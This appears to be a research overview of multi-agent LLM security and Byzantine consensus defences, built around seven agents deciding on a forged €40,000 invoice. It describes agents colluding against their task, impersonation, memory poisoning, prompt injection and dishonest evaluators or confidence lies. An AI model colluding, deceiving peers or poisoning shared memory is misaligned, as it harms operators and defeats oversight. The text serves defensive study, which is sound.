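# Collusion, Impersonation and Memory Corruption among AI Agents, and Consensus Protocols as a Defence

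## Agents that share messages and memory, and three ways they fail

In a group of AI agents, each agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages with the other agents. Developers use such groups for planning, coding and similar work. The agents rely on each other's messages and on shared memory, so the group can fail in three ways. Some agents may coordinate against the task (collusion), someone may pose as a member of the group (impersonation), or the shared memory may contain false records (memory corruption).

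Since around 1980, computer scientists have studied how to handle machines that break or send false messages. Their main tool is the consensus protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages that lets the honest members of a group agree on one value. Researchers still disagree about how much these protocols help against the three failures when the members are language-model agents.

### The parts of a group

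In *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, an agent has four parts: a language model, a role, memory that persists between tasks, and a set of tools. The role is usually just text in the prompt, so two agents with different roles may run on the same model. Many groups of agents also have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the work and hands it out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that the agents below the orchestrator typically carry out its instructions without checking them independently.

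Shared memory is any store that several agents can read and at least one can write to. Often it is a database searched by similarity of meaning. *SMSR* (2026) describes how the software turns a query into a list of numbers, fetches the stored entries whose numbers are closest to it, and gives their text to the model along with the question. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, a pool of messages that agents post to and read from also serves as shared memory in practice. Shared memory therefore lets one agent influence another without sending it a message, because the second agent can retrieve an entry that the first wrote some rounds earlier.

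### Seven agents and an invoice

Suppose a company uses seven agents to handle supplier payments. One reads incoming documents, five handle purchase orders, deliveries, bank details, the budget and fraud checks, and the seventh is the orchestrator. They share a notebook of what they have learned about suppliers. A forged invoice for €40,000 arrives in the name of a regular supplier, with a different bank account from the one the company last paid. All seven agents read the invoice and vote on whether to pay it or hold it. Four votes release the money, though consensus protocols usually require more than a simple majority.

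Take collusion. The orders agent and the deliveries agent both have an instruction to keep the queue of open invoices short. In a side conversation they settle that one will report a matching order and the other a delivery, though neither has looked. Two of the remaining five agents already lean towards paying, so the pair's votes make four and the money goes out. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, define collusion in much this way: some of the agents coordinate to steer the system away from its assigned objective while they go on taking part in the procedure. They also give it a measure. Let F score an outcome by the assigned objective, let x* be what the agents do in normal operation, and let x′ be the outcome when a coalition of at least two substitutes its own choices and the others keep to a baseline. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

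F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, for some Δ greater than zero.

If holding the forged invoice scores 0 and paying it scores −40,000, the pair counts as collusive for any Δ up to 40,000. The formula measures damage, not intention, so two agents that made the same honest mistake could produce the same drop. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also use a language model to check the agents' conversations for signs of a plot. They cite the 2026 incident between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case outside the laboratory.

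Impersonation can succeed even if all seven agents are honest. Suppose a fraudster posts a message in their channel under the bank-details agent's name, saying that it has telephoned the supplier and confirmed the new account. The other six believe it and vote to pay. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) lists this kind of attack among the risks that appear once agents work in groups. A cryptographic signature on each message would stop this fraudster. But as Chu points out, it would not help if the fraudster had taken control of the real bank-details agent, because the false message would then carry a genuine signature.

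Memory corruption can affect a vote even when nobody hostile is present that day. Suppose that a month earlier, the remarks field of another document announced a new account number for the supplier, and the reading agent copied it into the notebook. Now all seven agents look up the supplier, find a note that matches the invoice, and vote in good faith to pay. Chu works through a similar case in which a remark from an outside billing system enters a help-desk agent's memory and then reaches a second agent inside a summary. This is hard to detect because both the write and the later read look normal, and no single session contains evidence of both. Researchers call deliberate memory corruption "memory poisoning", and Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, found that every memory system they tested was susceptible to it.

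Much memory corruption is accidental. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists stale entries that keep circulating, unresolved contradictions, and entries whose origin is lost. An agent may also invent a fact. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how other agents accept the invented fact as valid and then reinforce it by repeating it to one another.

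Each failure can lead to another. The fraudster who impersonates the bank-details agent can write to the notebook under that agent's name, and honest agents can act on the entry long after the fraudster has gone. Two colluding agents can vouch for each other's false entries. Memory corruption can also lead to impersonation, since a corrupted list of approved agents would let a stranger in under a valid name. A defence that handles only one of the three failures may therefore leave an attacker free to use another.

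### What a consensus protocol promises

Much of the vocabulary for judging such a group goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, while traitors "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine agent, whether hijacked or merely broken, has the same freedom. It may lie, stay silent, tell different colleagues different things, or coordinate with other faulty agents.

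Here n is the number of agents and f is the largest number of Byzantine agents that a protocol is designed to tolerate. The classical one-third bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, gives f = 2 for the seven agents in the invoice group. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov built and measured a system of the same size, in which seven machines withstand two arbitrary faults.

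A protocol should provide agreement, validity and liveness. Agreement means all honest agents decide the same value; it fails if three of them record the invoice as paid and two record it as on hold. Liveness means the group eventually decides; it fails if the agents have not decided when the invoice falls due.

Validity means that the decided value meets some stated condition, which can be hard to choose. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan to be adopted, but they found "bad" hard to formalise and left it undefined. They argued that traitors can change a majority vote between attack and retreat only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This argument fails for the invoice, where the honest agents split three to two and the colluding pair tipped the result, because paying a forged invoice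 is bad however close the vote.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents try to agree on a number, and it defines a valid result in a way that a program can check. A result is valid if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them proposed it at the start. For a yes-or-no question, this rules out an answer only if every honest agent started with the opposite one. It also doesn't test whether the answer is true. In the poisoned-notebook case, the seven agents meet all three requirements, because they agree, they do so on time, and honest agents proposed the value, but the €40,000 is still lost.

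### Outvoting, identifying and isolating a bad agent

A defence can "work" against bad agents by doing any of three jobs, but a method that does one well may not do the others at all.

Outvoting a bad agent makes it harmless without identifying it. If all five honest agents vote to hold the invoice, two votes for payment change nothing, but the group still doesn't know which agents are bad. According to *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems*, working machines under the Byzantine model cannot automatically tell that others have failed, or which ones. In the invoice group, a lone dissenting vote might come from a faulty agent or from the only agent that noticed the account number.

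Identifying a bad agent takes evidence. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) contrasts fault tolerance, which keeps a system correct despite faulty parts, with accountability, which detects a failure afterwards and produces undeniable evidence against the part responsible. Accountability needs fewer machines. In *TNIC* (2025), a design for trusted network hardware, f + 1 machines are enough to detect f faults because a single correct machine can do the detecting, so two faults require three machines instead of seven. However, the fault takes effect before it is detected, and by then a malicious machine may have convinced the correct ones to delete data permanently. Accountability is therefore a poor choice for a bank transfer, but it may work well for a notebook entry that someone can restore.

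Some protocols combine the two jobs. The blockchain design in *ZLB* (2020) relies on a form of consensus that tolerates fewer than n/3 faulty machines out of n. If two honest machines nevertheless decide differently, every honest machine eventually identifies at least n/3 culprits, which means at least three in a group of seven. Only a disagreement triggers this, so no accusation follows when honest agents agree on a wrong payment. A compromised machine that has so far behaved correctly also goes undetected, unless a trusted mechanism can inspect its internal state. *GeoShield* (2025), on fault recovery in physical control systems, treats this as acceptable because such a machine does no harm, but that holds only while the machine continues to behave correctly.

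Isolating means cutting a suspect agent or memory entry off from the rest. If the invoice group mistakenly expels an honest member while two Byzantine agents remain, the six remaining agents can tolerate only one of them, because fewer than a third of the group may be Byzantine. Even when the group expels the right agent, that agent's entries stay in the notebook. To find and remove them, the group needs provenance, a record of who wrote each entry, when, and from what source. Castro and Liskov's system avoids having to identify the faulty machines by restoring every machine at regular intervals. It can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the machines fail within one short window.

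### How the agents differ from the machines of the theory

Classical protocols assume that honest members behave predictably. Castro and Liskov, for example, require machines to produce the same results whenever they process the same operations in the same order. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) traces this assumption through the correctness proofs of several standard protocols and explains that it allows correct machines to be checked by comparing them. But two honest language-model agents may assess the same invoice differently and so vote differently, which means a mismatch doesn't prove that either is faulty. Accountability is also harder, because witnesses usually check a machine's actions against the algorithm it was supposed to run, and they have no exact algorithm against which to check a language model's judgement.

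Chu's conclusion that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of such agents seems too strong. The assumption of predictability concerns only the honest members, and ordinary code can handle the votes of unpredictable ones. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), prompted agents failed to agree even where agreement is theoretically possible, but putting a classical filter around them restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from every other. Agents do seem to struggle on their own. Berdoz and colleagues found that groups often failed to agree even with no Byzantine members.

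Agents can also be persuaded by text, which may be the deeper difference. In the theory, a traitor can lie to a loyal general, but the general stays loyal. A language model receives both its instructions and its incoming material as text. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, describe prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model processes turn it away from its intended behaviour. They add that a badly worded request can accidentally have a similar effect. Retrieved memories pose the same danger because, according to *SMSR*, stored data in effect acts as instructions, and an attacker can get in by the same route that an agent uses to record useful experience. One Byzantine agent in the invoice group could therefore turn others Byzantine, and their number could exceed f during the vote.

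Persuasion can also undo decisions that the group has already made. In database protocols, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. Language-model agents, as *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) observes, keep revising their answers as they read one another's reasoning, so a majority may not last. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that an older mathematical model of opinion, in which each member moves towards an average of its neighbours' opinions, predicted single steps reasonably well but got the group's final position wrong.

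Finally, an honest agent can be wrong. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes his algorithm correctly, but an agent can follow every rule of a protocol and still misread an invoice, and a majority can misread it in the same way. Castro and Liskov warned that copying a service onto many machines brings little benefit when the machines tend to fail together, for example because the same software error affects all of them. Seven agents that run on the same model and consult the same notebook may have nearly the same problem.

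### Five views and three disputed questions

Researchers disagree about where a defence should start. Supporters of classical Byzantine agreement would run a proven protocol around the agents, so that up to f bad agents cannot break agreement among the rest. Others would weight each answer by its estimated quality instead of giving every agent an equal vote. Those who put identity first argue that counting votes is of little use until every message can be proven to come from its named sender. Others would start by checking what agents write to and retrieve from shared memory, because one false entry can mislead every voter. Researchers most worried about collusion would monitor what agents say and do together and cut off those that coordinate against the task.

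How much consensus can help depends on three questions. Can language-model agents carry out an agreement protocol themselves, or must ordinary code do it for them? Do the voting agents fail independently or together? And can a vote among memories expose a false entry when most of them may support it?

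## The case for classical Byzantine agreement

Classical Byzantine agreement is attractive mainly because a defender does not have to work out what the bad agents want or whether a persuasive message is sincere. A mathematical proof guarantees that up to f bad agents cannot break agreement, while a defence that scores answers or looks for suspicious conversations depends on the accuracy of its scores or its detector.

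Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the central result in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), two years before the paper that introduced the Byzantine generals. According to a later note by Lamport, people had generally assumed until then that three computers were enough to tolerate one faulty one.

### Why three generals are too few

In the version with generals, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues require that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. They assume that messages always arrive, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that he can tell when an expected message is missing. But a traitor can lie about what someone else told him.

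A loyal commander orders his two lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant now has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. He has to attack, because his commander is loyal.

Now the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow his own order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants have acted differently, which breaks the first condition.

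Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning and refer them to the 1980 paper for the proof. In that proof, Pease and colleagues construct three complete histories of who told what to whom. One honest party cannot tell the first history from the third, and another cannot tell the second from the third. In the third history, the two parties therefore record different values for the same faulty member. The proof allows for unlimited rounds of messages, so adding more rounds does not help.

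The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six agents tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two agents, and a single traitor among them would control only two of the six. The protocol would therefore let three generals tolerate one traitor, which is impossible, so no such protocol exists. The same argument shows that no group of 3f or fewer agents can tolerate f traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that this bound also applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

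### How four generals succeed

With a third lieutenant, a short procedure works. The commander sends his order to all three lieutenants, and each lieutenant repeats what he received to the other two. Each now has three reports, one direct and two second-hand. He follows the majority, or retreats if there is no majority.

If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so the true reports outnumber the false one two to one. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but all three lieutenants are then loyal and pass on what they received. Each ends up with the same three reports, applies the same rule to them and reaches the same decision.

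With f traitors, the procedure takes f + 1 rounds of messages, which Lamport and colleagues report is the fewest any solution can take. For seven agents with two traitors, the third round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages to settle what a single sender said. Lamport and colleagues considered their solutions resource-intensive. This seems less serious for language-model agents, since sending a short message takes few resources compared with calling a model, provided that ordinary code relays the messages and no model has to read them all.

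### From one sender to a vote

So far, only one member has had a value to send to the others. Dolev and colleagues (1982) describe Byzantine agreement this way, as a kind of guaranteed multicast of one value. But in the invoice group, every agent has its own vote. Pease and colleagues cover this case with a condition called interactive consistency. All honest members must finish with the same list of n values, and the entry for each honest member must be the value that member actually holds. The group can build the list by running the broadcast once for each member. Everyone then applies the same rule to the list, such as counting votes.

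Without a common list of votes, a Byzantine agent can make honest agents reach different results in a close vote. Suppose three honest agents want to hold the invoice and two want to pay it, while two Byzantine agents tell some colleagues "pay" and others "hold". Some honest agents then count four votes to three for payment, and others count five to two against it. If all the honest agents use the same list, they count the same seven votes, whatever the two Byzantine entries are.

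### What signatures change

The three generals fail to agree because a traitor can misreport someone else's order. A transferable signature, which any third party can check, prevents this, provided that agents can obtain signing keys and keep them safe.

In the signed version by Lamport and colleagues, the commander signs his order, and each lieutenant who receives it adds his own signature and passes it on. Each lieutenant keeps every properly signed order he receives. If a traitorous commander has signed "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, both lieutenants soon hold both orders, and they choose the same one because they apply the same fixed rule to the same set. They also know that the commander is a traitor, since only he could have signed both. With signatures, the broadcast works for any number of traitors, so three generals can tolerate one traitor.

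"Any number" applies only to the broadcast. In a vote, traitors in the majority could choose the outcome even if all honest agents agreed on the list of votes. If every honest agent votes to hold the invoice, those n − f votes must outnumber the f votes the traitors can cast, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives the same figure for systems with digital signatures. Tolerating two traitors would then require five agents instead of seven, provided every message arrives within a known time.

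### Quorum overlap and slow messages

Real networks delay messages, and an agent waiting for a reply cannot tell whether its colleague is slow or is staying silent on purpose. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol for such networks. Its members act as soon as they have a quorum of matching votes, which is 2f + 1 votes in a group of 3f + 1. Any two quorums A and B must then share members:

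|A ∩ B| ≥ (2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

At most f of the shared members are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Since an honest member never votes for two conflicting decisions, two quorums cannot back conflicting decisions.

For the seven agents, f is 2 and a quorum is five. Any two groups of five share at least three agents, and at most two of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. With a simple majority of four, two groups might share only one agent, and that agent could be Byzantine. The five honest agents can always decide without the other two, whereas a quorum of six would let two silent agents block every decision.

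A quorum of five would also have stopped the colluding pair in the invoice example, who reached four votes with two mistaken colleagues and would have needed a third. But the three votes to hold the invoice would have fallen short too, so the group would need a default, such as making no payment until five agents agree.

Signatures don't reduce the number of agents needed when messages can be delayed. If two of five agents are Byzantine, the group has to be able to act on three replies, because two agents may never answer. Suppose one honest agent and the two Byzantine ones sign a record that an invoice is paid while the other two honest agents are cut off. Someone later asks whether the invoice is paid and hears from the two who were cut off and a Byzantine agent who conceals the payment. The asker wrongly concludes that it is unpaid, even though every signature is genuine. Castro and Liskov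 give the general argument for n agents, of which up to f are Byzantine. Two sets of n − f agents may share only n − 2f members, and f of those may be Byzantine, so n − 3f must be at least one to guarantee that the sets share an honest agent.

A protocol could instead treat every slow member as faulty. Castro and Liskov considered this dangerous because an attacker could then delay honest machines until the group expelled them, and delaying a machine is generally easier than taking control of it.

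### Three phases and a change of leader

Castro and Liskov's protocol keeps identical copies of a service on several machines by making them process the same requests in the same order. One machine at a time leads and proposes the order. Suppose the invoice agents use the protocol for their payment log, and a request arrives to record the invoice as held.

In the first phase, pre-prepare, the leader gives the request the next number, say 58, and sends the other agents that number with a fingerprint of the request. In the prepare phase, each agent that has accepted no other request as number 58 under this leader tells everyone that it accepts this one. An agent completes this phase once it has the leader's message and four matching acceptances, which together make a quorum of five. Because quorums overlap, no two honest agents can complete this phase with different requests for number 58,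 even if the leader sent different requests to different agents.

In the commit phase, each agent announces that it knows a quorum has accepted the entry, and it waits for five such announcements before writing the entry. This phase protects the log when the leader changes. Without it, one agent might write entry 58 just before the leader failed, while no other agent yet knew that a quorum had accepted it. A new leader could then give number 58 to a different request. Five announcements mean that at least three honest agents have evidence that a quorum accepted the entry. The requester accepts the result after three matching replies (f + 1 in general), because at least one of them comes from an honest agent.

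The agents replace a leader that seems to have stopped working. Each agent starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the agent has carried out the request, the agent stops following the current leader and sends everyone a report of the requests for which it had collected a quorum. Leadership passes in a fixed rotation. The new leader gathers reports from five agents and must propose again, under its old number, any request that may already have taken effect. Any five agents include at least one honest agent from the quorum that approved such a request, so at least one report includes it. The other agents use the same reports to work out which requests the new leader must propose again, so a bad leader cannot drop one.

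Two Byzantine agents cannot force repeated leader changes, since each change requires reports from at least f + 1 agents. Because leadership rotates, at most f bad leaders can serve in a row. Each failed change doubles the waiting time before the next. Castro and Liskov's protocol guarantees an eventual decision only if message delays do not keep outgrowing these waiting times, though agreement does not depend on timing.

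In Castro and Liskov's tests, a shared file system built on the protocol ran only 3% slower than a standard one without copies. This figure covers only normal operation, because the software they tested could not yet change leaders.

### Trimming extreme numbers

Agents that need to agree on a number can use a simpler rule called a trimming filter. Each agent discards the f highest and f lowest values it receives before computing its next value.

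Suppose five agents with f = 1 have to decide how many thousands of euros to set aside for disputed invoices. The four honest agents propose 10, 12, 13 and 15. The Byzantine agent tells one of them 0 and another 50.

| | Values received | Plain average | Values after trimming | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told 0 | 0, 10, 12, 13, 15 | 10 | 10, 12, 13 | 11.7 |
| Agent told 50 | 10, 12, 13, 15, 50 | 20 | 12, 13, 15 | 13.3 |

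The lie drives the plain averages 10 apart, although the honest proposals differed by at most 5. The trimmed averages are 1.7 apart, and further rounds bring the honest agents closer still. A false value can pass the filter only if at least one value lies above it and one below it. With a single liar, both of those come from honest agents, so any false value that passes is within the honest range. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* points out that an adversary can still evade the filter by proposing values inside that range. For example, a false proposal of 14 passes the filter and raises the result slightly.

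The filter works only for values that have an order, such as budgets, prices or risk scores, and not for written plans. It also doesn't change the result of a yes-or-no vote, because removing the same number of votes from each end leaves the same side in the majority.

All these methods also depend on which members can communicate directly. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, agreement in a network with missing links requires f to be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Seven agents that communicate only through an orchestrator have a connectivity of one, so they cannot tolerate even one Byzantine agent. Signatures relax this condition. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages work as long as the honest members can reach one another through honest members, so the seven agents would still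 need an honest orchestrator.

### Colluding traitors and false inputs

The one-third bound already allows for full collusion among the faulty agents. Lamport and colleagues let traitors forge one another's signatures so that they can collude. Castro and Liskov assume an adversary who coordinates the faulty machines and also delays messages between the correct ones. Two colluding agents in a group of seven therefore threaten agreement no more than two that fail separately. This is probably the best argument for the classical view as a defence against collusion, because nobody has to detect the collusion. The argument holds only while at most f agents are bad.

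Agreement does not protect against a false input, such as the poisoned notebook. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms can only ensure that all processors use the same one. For important inputs they recommend several devices; a missile defence system, for example, should have several radars as well as several computers. Seven agents that read one forged invoice are like seven computers connected to one radar. They need a second source, such as a phone call to the supplier on a known number, rather than an eighth agent reading the same invoice.

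Castro and Liskov similarly concede that a faulty user with access to a shared file can write garbage into it, and that all the correct machines will then store the same garbage. They limit the damage by checking who may change what and letting the service withdraw a user's access.

### Agreement among only enough agents

Some tasks don't need the whole group to agree. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines an "imperfect" Byzantine generals problem for tasks that need at least k agents to act together, such as a hunt in which a few predators must catch one prey. Only agents that have seen the target may act. To prevent an attempt by too few, either no honest agents act or at least k do. If all honest agents have seen the target, at least k must act.

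Let t be the number of attackers. In each round, every agent still in favour tells the others, and it remains in favour only if it counts at least k + t votes, of which at least k must be honest. After the last round, the agents still in favour act if they count at least k votes. The protocol is vulnerable when at least one but fewer than k honest agents remain in favour, because the attackers' votes could then make some of them act. But even with votes from all t attackers, these agents count fewer than k + t votes, so they all drop out one round later. The attackers therefore have to create this situation in the last round, and a shared random source hides which round is the last until it arrives. If the last round is equally likely to be any of twenty, an attack succeeds with probability at most 5%.

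This can require fewer agents than classical agreement. For the protocol to start when the attackers stay silent, at least k + t honest agents must be in favour, so it needs k + 2t agents in total. With k = 2 and three attackers, that is eight agents, compared with ten under the classical bound. There is no saving once k is larger than t.

Mao and colleagues tested the protocol in simulated hunts, a corridor task and two battles from the computer game StarCraft. Its robustness score was above 96% in every setting except one of the battles, where it was 51.5%. A rival defence that takes the majority over random subsets of the messages scored between 6.3% and 100%. The agents in these tests were trained for the games. Mao and colleagues suggest that general AI agents could follow the protocol through simple instructions in their prompts, but that is much less certain. The protocol would suit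 a rule that at least three agents must start a fraud check together or not at all, but not the payment log, where every honest agent needs the same entry.

### Language models behind a leader

Castro and Liskov already handled machines that give different answers, for example because each reads its own clock. In their protocol, the leader picks one value and attaches it to the request, so the group agrees on that value instead of each machine computing its own. A protocol can treat a language model's answer the same way. However, a bad leader may send the same wrong value to everyone, so the other members need a fixed rule for deciding whether a value is acceptable. Such a rule is easy to write for a clock reading, but nobody has one for judging whether an invoice is genuine. Designers of protocols for language-model agents have used other language models instead.

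BlockAgents, from 2024, was an early system of this kind. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes how it works. Some agents propose answers and others evaluate them. The first evaluator to put its assessments into a valid block, a batch of records for a blockchain, becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block over several rounds, and a majority vote adds it to the chain. If the leader does not win a majority within a set number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader. A majority is a weaker requirement than a classical quorum. In a group of seven with two liars, majority votes alone could not rule out conflicting decisions, so the blockchain has to provide the remaining protection.

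A successor, Trusted MultiLLMN, is closer to the classical design. It has a prepare phase and a commit phase modelled on HotStuff, a later leader-based protocol. It requires a two-thirds quorum, with votes weighted by reputation. Each follower votes for the leader's answer only if it considers that answer better than its own.

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, an honest machine accepts any valid request that the leader has numbered, so the honest machines always form a quorum by themselves. In Trusted MultiLLMN, however, an honest agent withholds its vote if it prefers its own answer. Disagreement among honest agents can therefore leave a round without a decision, even if no agent is Byzantine.

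Jo has two objections to relying on a leader. The first is that each failed leader delays the group by another round of slow calls to language models. In a group of seven with a fixed rotation, two bad leaders in a row would postpone the decision to the third round. The second is that the group can settle on a mediocre answer. In Jo's example, seven agents have written answers of differing quality, and the fourth agent becomes leader with a mediocre one. It wins the votes of agents four to seven, a majority, although better answers are available. No agent has to break a rule for this to happen, since the protocol guarantees only that the group agrees on one answer, and the group votes only on the leader's.

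## The case for weighing answers by quality

The leader in Jo's example won with a mediocre answer because the group voted on one proposal and never compared it with the others. Classical protocols ignore quality by design. A loyal lieutenant cannot tell a true order from a false one by reading it, so he can only count reports. Language-model agents can often judge the answer itself. Suppose one of the seven invoice agents reports that 12 items at €40 each, with 5% off every item beyond the tenth, cost €480. Any other agent can redo the sum and get €476. Supporters of weighing answers by quality argue that giving both answers equal weight discards useful information.

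Three protocols apply this idea, and they differ mainly in who rates the answers. In CP-WBFT each agent rates its own answer, in DecentLLMs a separate panel rates all the answers, and in Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) each agent rates the answers it receives. The choice of rater matters because a bad agent can lie in any rating it is allowed to give.

### CP-WBFT: each agent rates itself

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerant consensus (CP-WBFT). The method measures an agent's confidence in its answer in two ways.

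In the prompt-level probe, the agent must add a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its answer. The agent follows a written scale on which anything below 0.2 means "very uncertain" and anything above 0.8 means near certainty. Ordinary software then extracts the score.

The hidden-state probe instead uses the model's internal computations. As a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. The probe averages one chosen layer's lists over the whole answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers and passes them to a small classifier. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, so its output estimates the probability that a new answer is right. For two versions of Meta's Llama model, it correctly classified about 84% to 85% of test answers in mathematics and 93% to 95% in a safety task.

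The protocol then has two steps. Each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence:

R = arg maxᵣ (1/|Aᵣ|) Σ Cᵢ, summed over the agents i in Aᵣ.

Here Aᵣ is the set of agents that support answer r, and Cᵢ is the confidence of agent i. Unlike in a weighted vote, the number of supporters only breaks ties, so one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six with an average of 0.90. This helps when the lone agent is right, but it leaves the group vulnerable when that agent lies about its confidence.

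### Six bad agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, six of which they labelled Byzantine, on ten questions each from two benchmarks, GSM8K and XSTest. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, including a version of the sum above with concert tickets instead of invoice items. XSTest checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, such as a request for Minnie Mouse's home address.

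When every agent could communicate with every other, the prompt-level probe raised the share of agents with the right answer from 70% to 90% on GSM8K, but only from 26% to 30% on XSTest. The hidden-state probe raised it from 14% to 100% on both. Zheng and colleagues describe the hidden-state result as fault tolerance at a fault rate of 85.7%, well above the classical limit of one-third. They also got 100% with 14 "Byzantine" agents out of 15.

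The word "Byzantine" is misleading here because the six agents were just weaker models. In the prompt-level tests, the bad agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and the good one on GPT-4o-mini. All were given the same instructions, which included assessing their confidence honestly. Zheng and colleagues also picked questions that the stronger model usually answered correctly and the weaker one usually got wrong.

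The starting scores show that these adversaries were mild. If 70% of the seven agents were right before any discussion, an average of 4.9 agents were right on each question. At most one of them was the good agent, so the six "Byzantine" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. In the hidden-state test they did start out wrong, but all six then switched to the good agent's answer, which a traitor would not do.

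### Why the one-third bound still holds

The one-third bound concerns the worst that f bad agents could do. A protocol would refute it only by working against every possible strategy, but Zheng and colleagues tested agents that had no strategy. An obvious better attack on the prompt-level version is for a single bad agent to give a wrong answer and report a confidence of 1.0.

The tasks also give honest agents information that the generals lack. In the proof with three generals, a loyal lieutenant receives identical messages in two different situations and has no other way to tell them apart. An agent with a maths problem can also work from the problem itself. If every honest agent can solve it alone, each can ignore its colleagues, and all the honest agents will give the same right answer however many of the others are bad. The bound doesn't apply to this case, because it limits what members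 can learn from one another's messages. Real agents can solve only some problems alone. On the rest, the number of bad agents they can withstand depends on how well they recognise a colleague's right answer.

The measurements differ too. A classical protocol must bring all honest agents to the same decision, while Zheng and colleagues measured how often answers were right. With six Byzantine agents out of seven, the classical requirement is met automatically, because there is only one honest agent. In one test, where all messages passed through a weak agent at the centre of the network, the group's chosen answer was right on all ten questions, but on average only two of the seven agents ended up holding it. That may be good enough for answering a question, but not for keeping the payment log, because all honest agents must agree on its contents.

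On tasks with checkable answers, a group can therefore withstand more than a third of its members being bad, and this does not contradict the theory. The measured figure applies only to similar tasks and adversaries.

### DecentLLMs: a panel of evaluators

Jo responds to the problems with leaders by removing the leader. In DecentLLMs, worker agents write answers and evaluator agents score them. The user sends the question to all the workers, and each answers without seeing the others' work. The workers send their answers to the evaluators through a reliable broadcast, a classical protocol that prevents a bad worker from giving different evaluators different answers.

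Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, with higher scores for better answers. The scores cover contradictions of known facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic. The evaluators broadcast their scores in the same way, so all the honest ones hold the same set of scores for each answer.

They combine the scores with the geometric median. If Aₖ is the list of five scores from evaluator k, the geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

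z* = arg min_z Σₖ ‖z − Aₖ‖.

If each list had one score instead of five, the geometric median would be the ordinary median. A single evaluator can move an average by any amount by giving a more extreme score, but it has much less influence on the geometric median, because a distant list pulls on the result no harder than a close one. The answer with the highest combined score is selected, and all honest evaluators arrive at the same answer.

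The protocol needs an honest majority among both workers and evaluators, and it assumes that messages are signed and arrive within a known maximum delay. Its claimed tolerance is therefore consistent with the classical result for such networks, which requires at least 2f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones.

Jo gives one example in detail, with ten workers and nine evaluators, including one dishonest agent in each role. The dishonest worker inserted advertisements and changed numbers. The dishonest evaluator gave that worker full marks and everyone else zero. The winning answer scored 88.2 out of 100 and was correct. Jo then kept the eight honest evaluators and added more dishonest ones. The group still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest.

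In the paper's example, the eight honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the dishonest answer 181. With a plain average, each dishonest evaluator would have added 100 points to the dishonest answer and none to the best one, so the best answer would have survived five dishonest evaluators but not six. The geometric median allowed the group to withstand one more. It should matter more against a subtler lie. If the honest evaluators had given the dishonest answer 80 points each, or 640 in total, a single dishonest evaluator could have made it win under a plain average.

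Scoring quality is probably a bigger worry. In the same example, a wrong answer scored 83.0, while two correct answers scored 80.4 and 55.6. Jo acknowledges that the evaluators need to become more reliable.

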